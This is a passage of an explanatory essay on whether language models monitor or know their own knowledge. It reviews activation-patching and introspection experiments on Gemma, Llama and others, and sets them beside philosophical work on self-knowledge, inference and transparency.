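2. They ran it again with the input for the answer's tokens replaced by an average taken from other questions. Gemma could no longer tell which answer it was checking, and $d'$ fell to 0.09.
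3. They repeated the damaged run but restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 30 raised $d'$ to 0.89, about 74% of the way back.

Restoring the activations at the position after the line break had no effect, even though a probe could predict Gemma's verdict from them. The activations at the line break therefore contain information about the answer that Gemma can use to judge it.

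However, Gemma doesn't depend on the line break. When the researchers ran the check with the answer intact and replaced only the line break's activations with an average, $d'$ barely changed. Replacing the activations at the last token of the answer sharply reduced $d'$ in the early and middle layers. In layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with only that token replaced and 0.31 with both replaced. The two positions seem to carry some of the same information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other.

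### Why privileged access isn't enough

Singh and colleagues require second-order computation to represent something about another internal state, for instance that the model guessed its answer. A separate signal that can disagree with the answer would not meet this requirement by itself. They compare second-order computation to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

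A model can have privileged access to its own behaviour without monitoring itself through a separate process. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models that then predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. They acknowledge that such a model could work out what it would answer and base its prediction on that. Another model couldn't do the same, but the first model would only be answering the question, without representing how it does so.

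Singh and colleagues re-tested two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, models predict labels that come from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) took sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and trained a probe on the model's activations to detect whether a sentence described something unethical. They divided the sentences into two groups by the probe's output, showed the model some examples with their group labels, and asked it to label the rest. The model did well, as if it could read its own activations.

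But the groups largely matched whether a sentence described something unethical, which the model could tell by reading it. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it still measured a definite pattern in the activations, but one with no obvious meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to what they would have achieved by always choosing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used patterns found without any labels. For these, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better, though it saw only the representations of the words before the model's layers had processed them.

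Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that study, models had to predict how strongly their activations represented a fact they had learned and a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The labels divided each strength into three levels. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier whose only inputs were two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

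| Model and prediction | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier that sees two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false claim | 42% | 50% |

These re-tests show that the models could have succeeded without access to their own states. They don't show that the models lack such access, and Singh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. A model might be able to report some of its states but not an arbitrary pattern.

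The second re-test concerns Anthropic's experiments on whether models notice changes to their activations. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as the sea, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The text is the same whether or not they add anything, so the model needs information about its internal state to succeed. But it could succeed by noticing that something is unusual, without representing it as a change to its activations.

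Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 49% of these trials, but on only 11% of the trials with a real injection. It never reported one when there was neither an injection nor a changed prompt, so its reports would have looked reliable without the added trials.

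Gemma had only two options in this version, so it couldn't say that the prompt was responsible. When the researchers added that option, none of the models that had detected injections could reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. With one set of instructions, for example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified injections 40% of the time and attributed them to the prompt 38% of the time. The Claude models in Anthropic's original experiments might have done better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on them. Even a model that passed might only have learned the typical signs of each kind of change.

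### Monitoring or rereading

Singh and colleagues did not examine the error-detection experiments, but they list three things that would strengthen a claim of second-order monitoring. The model should use the signal as information about its own processing, the signal should generalise in a way that fits what it supposedly represents, and researchers should be able to distinguish it from simpler cues that accompany it.

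The evidence is strongest that Gemma uses its signal. Patching shows that the signal can affect whether Gemma accepts an answer, and Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it flagged but only 27% of the wrong answers it accepted. The signal generalised unevenly between tasks. A probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.93, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the other task.

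The evidence does not meet the third requirement, because Gemma could have caught its errors by rereading its answers. When it checked an answer, it received the question and answer as text in a new prompt, without the activations from the run that produced the answer. Another model could have read the same text, but the experiment did not include one. In the comparison between Qwen and Llama, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's visible answers.

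Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma could judge answers it hadn't given. They used 1,929 questions and showed Gemma either its own answer or a wrong one from GPT-4o, without any sign of which model had written it.

| Wrong answer | Share Gemma accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible alternative | 31% |
| Clearly wrong answer on the same topic | 11% |
| Unrelated answer | 2% |

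Gemma accepted its own wrong answers more often than other wrong answers, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as a bias towards answers it generated itself. But its own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the others cover all the questions, most of which it could answer. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can easily reject Melbourne. A fair comparison would use only questions that Gemma got wrong.

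Probes trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. We would expect this if the signal represents how well an answer fits a question. A signal that Gemma had guessed should carry over less well to answers it never gave.

Rereading could in principle still reveal something about how a model produced its answer, because reading the answer after the same preceding text recreates the activations the model had when writing it. But the evidence that Gemma uses this information is weak. In their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues also steered, patched and averaged the activations at the position just before the answer, which determine its first token. None of these changes affected confidence.

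They take this as support for a second-order account, because it shows that Gemma forms its confidence in a different place from its answer. It also suggests that the confidence doesn't come from monitoring the state that determined the answer, though this isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model also help to produce the answer. The researchers leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

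The disagreement is partly about what "second-order" means. In Fleming and Daw's model, a person can judge their own decisions exactly as they would judge someone else's, so a separate evaluation of the text could count as second-order. But the Gemma experiments don't distinguish that model from the postdecisional one, in which processing of the same question continues for longer. The evidence doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' standard. The simplest explanation is that Gemma evaluates finished answers with the same abilities it uses to evaluate any other text, which can still catch real errors.

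### A test before and after reinforcement learning

None of these experiments compared a model before and after training with a calibration reward. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) made a related comparison. It planted errors in partly written solutions and recorded whether the model continued with something like "Wait", which often introduces a correction. When researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, its sensitivity to planted errors ($d'$) rose from 0.57 to 1.09. It wrote "Wait" after 74% of the solutions with an error, up from 47%, but also after 25% of those without one, up from 20%.

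The result depended on the models' earlier training. In models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised $d'$ from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion. The experiment also used planted errors, so it measured how well models check text, which they could do with or without monitoring their own processing.

A test of second-order monitoring would need to separate the two:

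1. Collect a fixed set of the model's answers before training, including wrong answers that it repeats in every sample.
2. Train one copy with the correctness-only reward and another with a calibration reward. Train a different model, as an outsider, to judge the first model's answers from the text.
3. Have the original model, both copies and the outsider judge the fixed answers. Compare how well they separate right answers from wrong ones that are equally probable and equally consistent.
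4. In the original model and both copies, weaken the recall of a fact just before the answer, but make the model give the same answer as before. As a control, make the prompt unusual without disturbing recall.

In the last step, the words of the answer stay the same, so a model that only evaluates text should keep the same confidence. A model that monitors how it produced the answer should become less confident when its recall is weaker, but not when only the prompt is unusual.

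| What training changed | Judgements of the fixed answers | Confidence when recall is weaker but the answer is the same |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for rejecting an answer | More rejections of both right and wrong answers, with no change in AUROC | Unchanged |
| The ability to evaluate text | Higher AUROC, which an equally capable outsider could match | Unchanged |
| Monitoring of the model's own state | Higher AUROC, probably above the outsider's | Lower |

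A drop in confidence in the last step wouldn't by itself show that a separate process monitors recall, because the intervention might lower confidence directly. For example, the model might report low confidence whenever an activation is unusually large. The researchers would need to disturb recall in several ways, including some not used in training, and also strengthen the recall of some wrong answers. If a monitor tracks recall, the model's confidence in those wrong answers should rise.

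Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward is more likely to improve a model's ability to evaluate text than to produce self-monitoring. Models can already evaluate text to some extent before this training, and self-monitoring would raise the reward only if it added to what that ability provides.

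## Whether self-knowledge inferred from cues is genuine

If trained models judge their answers from cues, or by rereading them, we might conclude that they only imitate self-knowledge. But people rely heavily on cues too, and hardly anyone would say that people have no idea what they know. This suggests a short argument:

1. People have genuine knowledge of what they know.
2. They largely infer it from cues.
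3. So inferring self-knowledge from cues does not by itself make it spurious.

The conclusion follows, but it only removes one objection to the claim that language models can have self-knowledge. It does not show that any model has it, because a model's cues could still be too unreliable or of the wrong kind.

### Do people know what they know?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains that, in philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own sensations, thoughts and beliefs. Knowing what one knows is harder, because it also depends on whether those beliefs are true. For example, someone who correctly reports believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia still doesn't know it, because the capital is Canberra.

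People judge their own knowledge imperfectly. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment, students' feelings of knowing agreed better with other people's feelings about the same questions (an average gamma of 0.41) than with the students' own later results (0.28). But these were all questions the students had already failed to answer. Most cases outside the laboratory are easier. For example, few adults are wrong about whether they can name the street they live on.

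*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a well-known challenge to introspection, reviews experiments in which people misidentified what had influenced their judgements or didn't notice that a judgement had changed. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones.

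Nisbett and Wilson argue that even when people explain their own judgements correctly, they are applying a general theory of what causes what, which happens to be right in that case. Stockbrokers can say roughly how much weight they give to a company's earnings, but they may just be repeating what they learned in training. A better test would also ask each broker how a neighbouring broker weighs the same factors. If that answer predicted the broker's own choices as well as the self-report did, the self-report would show no special insight.

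This scepticism is about the processes behind judgements. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people can directly access a lot of private knowledge, including facts about their past and what they are paying attention to. So people could know that they know something but be wrong about why they feel sure of it.

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, goes further and argues that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting evidence, with the same faculty they use to understand other people. They have some extra evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech. He discusses experiments like Bem and McConnell's, in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write essays in favor of them. Students who think they freely chose to write the essay then report weaker opposition. Nisbett and Wilson think such students really have changed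 their minds without noticing. Carruthers thinks they haven't, and that they choose the answer that makes what they did seem less bad. On either reading, the students are mistaken about their own opinions.

Such mistakes rule out infallible self-knowledge, but the argument requires only the ordinary, fallible kind. A reviewer of Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who interpret evidence about themselves could still know their own minds better than they know other people's, since evidence about themselves may be easier to get. If Carruthers is right, his view mostly strengthens the second premise.

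### Do they infer it?

Direct-access theorists deny the second premise, but their best recent evidence, from Krasnoff and Souza, concerns what people are currently holding in mind. The argument is compatible with some direct access of that kind. It would fail only if cue-based judgements were never knowledge, just good guesses.

The chapter *Self-Knowledge and Inference* gives a reason to think that beliefs about oneself inferred from cues can be knowledge. It defends inferentialism, the view that people mainly know their own beliefs and desires by inference. If someone has good evidence that they want something, and draws a sound inference from it, they know that they want it. The inference can be quick and unconscious. The chapter uses an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, in which a woman called Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away her son's outgrown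 clothes, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance reveals a pregnancy. If she concludes that she does want another child, it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't know this because she had to work it out.

A published comment on Carruthers's essay raises a difficulty. Suppose someone infers that they oppose higher fees because they have said so in inner speech. They need a reason to think they usually believe what they say to themselves, and it's hard to see how they could have checked this without another way of finding out what they believe. The problem doesn't arise when people judge whether their own answers are correct. A quiz player can look up how often the names that came to mind quickly were right, and correctness feedback provides the same check for a model.

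The argument doesn't depend on whether language models have conscious experience. One could object that people feel their cues, and that this feeling makes the judgement self-knowledge. But in Koriat's experiment, wrong letters strengthened people's feeling of knowing just as right ones did. A feeling is evidence of knowing only to the extent that it correlates with being right, and a signal nobody feels could correlate equally well.

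### Four ways to predict the same answers

The argument leaves open which cues count. Imagine four ways of predicting whether a model's answers are right, all with the same calibration and discrimination on familiar questions:

- A topic table lists the model's success rate on each topic.
- An observer, which is a separate system, has studied the model's record question by question.
- A consistency gauge reads how concentrated the model's own probabilities are on one answer.
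- An evaluator, which is the model itself, considers afresh whether its answer is true.

We can work out how the confidence from each would behave when something changes:

| Situation | Topic table | Observer | Consistency gauge | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns who was bishop in 1320 | Unchanged | Unchanged until new results arrive | Rises | Rises |
| The model forgets it again | Unchanged | Unchanged until new results arrive | Falls, unless another name takes over | Falls, unless a wrong name seems convincing |
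| The questions move to a new topic | Overall average | Based on the most similar past questions | Still varies by question, but the percentages may be off | Depends on what the model knows about the topic |
| The model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia | High | Low if the record covers this error, otherwise probably high | High | High, unless the model recalls a conflicting fact |

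The gauge and the evaluator are better candidates for self-knowledge than the table because they respond to what the model knows now. The table does contain knowledge about the model, but it is like a person's knowledge that they are bad with names, which a friend could have in the same way.

When a model firmly holds a false belief, the observer has the advantage over the gauge if it has seen the model make that mistake before. The gauge is closest to the model's own state, but it indicates high confidence in a wrong answer.

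Nelson and colleagues' results suggest that the best predictor would combine public and private information, since each source had information that the other lacked. Among questions that other people found about equally difficult, students' own feelings still predicted which ones they would recognise (gamma 0.34), while the small remaining differences in difficulty barely helped (0.08). Among questions that students' feelings didn't separate, other people's success rates still predicted recognition (0.28).

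### Knowledge about oneself and ways of getting it

In his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), the philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes peculiar access from privileged access. People have peculiar access to their own minds if they can learn about them in a way that doesn't work for anyone else's. They have privileged access, in his sense, if their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. Studies of language models usually test for information that an outsider lacks, which is closer to peculiar access. The consistency gauge has some peculiar access, but this gives it no advantage in accuracy on questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

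Even the gauge's information is only partly private, because anyone who can sample the model's answers many times can estimate its consistency. Song and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Singh and colleagues describe, therefore require a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that could read its consistency in a single run might pass this test if an outsider needed many samples, but it would fail if an outsider could predict equally well from the question alone.

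Peculiar access doesn't require a special faculty either. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Carruthers considers cues, such as study time, that people use well when judging themselves but not when judging others. He replies that a general faculty for understanding minds could have learned these cues only in a person's own case because it had no chance to learn them elsewhere. Feedback on whether its answers are correct could likewise teach a model to use their consistency as a cue, without giving it a separate capacity for introspection. Cassam (2017), in *What asymmetry?*, similarly argues that knowledge of oneself and knowledge of others differ in the kinds of evidence they typically rest on.

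An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues summarise, shows that a model can have accurate knowledge about itself even when it is unclear how the model got it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose things such as condos and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person cared about five attributes, with randomly assigned weights. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

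The models' reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, without this training, barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). The result therefore can't come from common beliefs about what buyers want, which is the kind of explanation Nisbett and Wilson worried about with stockbrokers. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice the examples didn't cover.

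But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have stored facts about the models' preferences. The models could then have recalled these like any other facts, without monitoring how they made a decision. Either way, they would have knowledge about themselves, but only monitoring would let them detect a decision that departed from their usual preferences.

### Does the source matter if the judgement is dependable?

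Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if a dependable process produced it. On their view, a topic table that gave dependable confidence would be as good as an inner monitor. A developer who only wants to know when a model should look something up might well agree.

It is hard to say on which questions, and under what conditions, the process has to be dependable. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 capitals and the table gives 90% confidence for each. If the model then forgets half of the capitals it knew and gets them wrong, its accuracy falls to 45% while the table still gives 90%. A consistency gauge would usually detect the loss. Because the source of a confidence judgement affects which changes in the model it can remain accurate through, a reliabilist can prefer the gauge without valuing inner sources for their own sake.

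Being dependable still wouldn't be enough for Singh and colleagues, who require a model to represent its own state. But they also recognise views such as Carruthers's, on which self-knowledge comes from inference, and say these are easier to satisfy. A model could therefore have genuine self-knowledge by Carruthers's standard but not by theirs.

### Asking whether it is true

People can also find out what they believe without looking inward. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone wondering whether they think there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not their own mind. Philosophers call this transparency.

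Byrne treats knowing one's own beliefs as an inference from a statement, $p$, to the conclusion "I believe that $p$". People can't reason from a premise without believing it, so the conclusion is true even when the premise is false. Someone who trusts a fortune-teller's promise that they will meet a beautiful stranger can correctly conclude that they believe it. The inference works even though it looks terrible, since the fact that a war is coming is no evidence of what anyone believes. It works only for one's own beliefs, because considering whether the war will happen doesn't reveal what a friend believes about it.

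The evaluator uses a similar method. It judges the answer "Sydney" by considering Australia, not its own activations. Another model evaluating the same answer would find out its own belief, not the first model's. The evaluator can therefore have peculiar access to its beliefs without inspecting its internal state.

A calibration reward, however, scores whether the answer is right, not whether the model believes it. Byrne notes that the matching inference from $p$ to "I know that $p$" lacks the same guarantee. A model that firmly but falsely believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could conclude that it believes this and that it knows it, but only the first conclusion would be true. The model can't discover the error through transparency unless it changes its mind when it reconsiders the question.

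Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering whether something is true may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. Byrne's account is most convincing when someone recalls a fact, such as where Barack Obama was born, without reopening the question. A model that works through a question again in writing may reach a better judgement than the one behind its first answer. Its new confidence could then be a better guide to whether the first answer is right, but a worse guide to what the model knew when it gave that answer.
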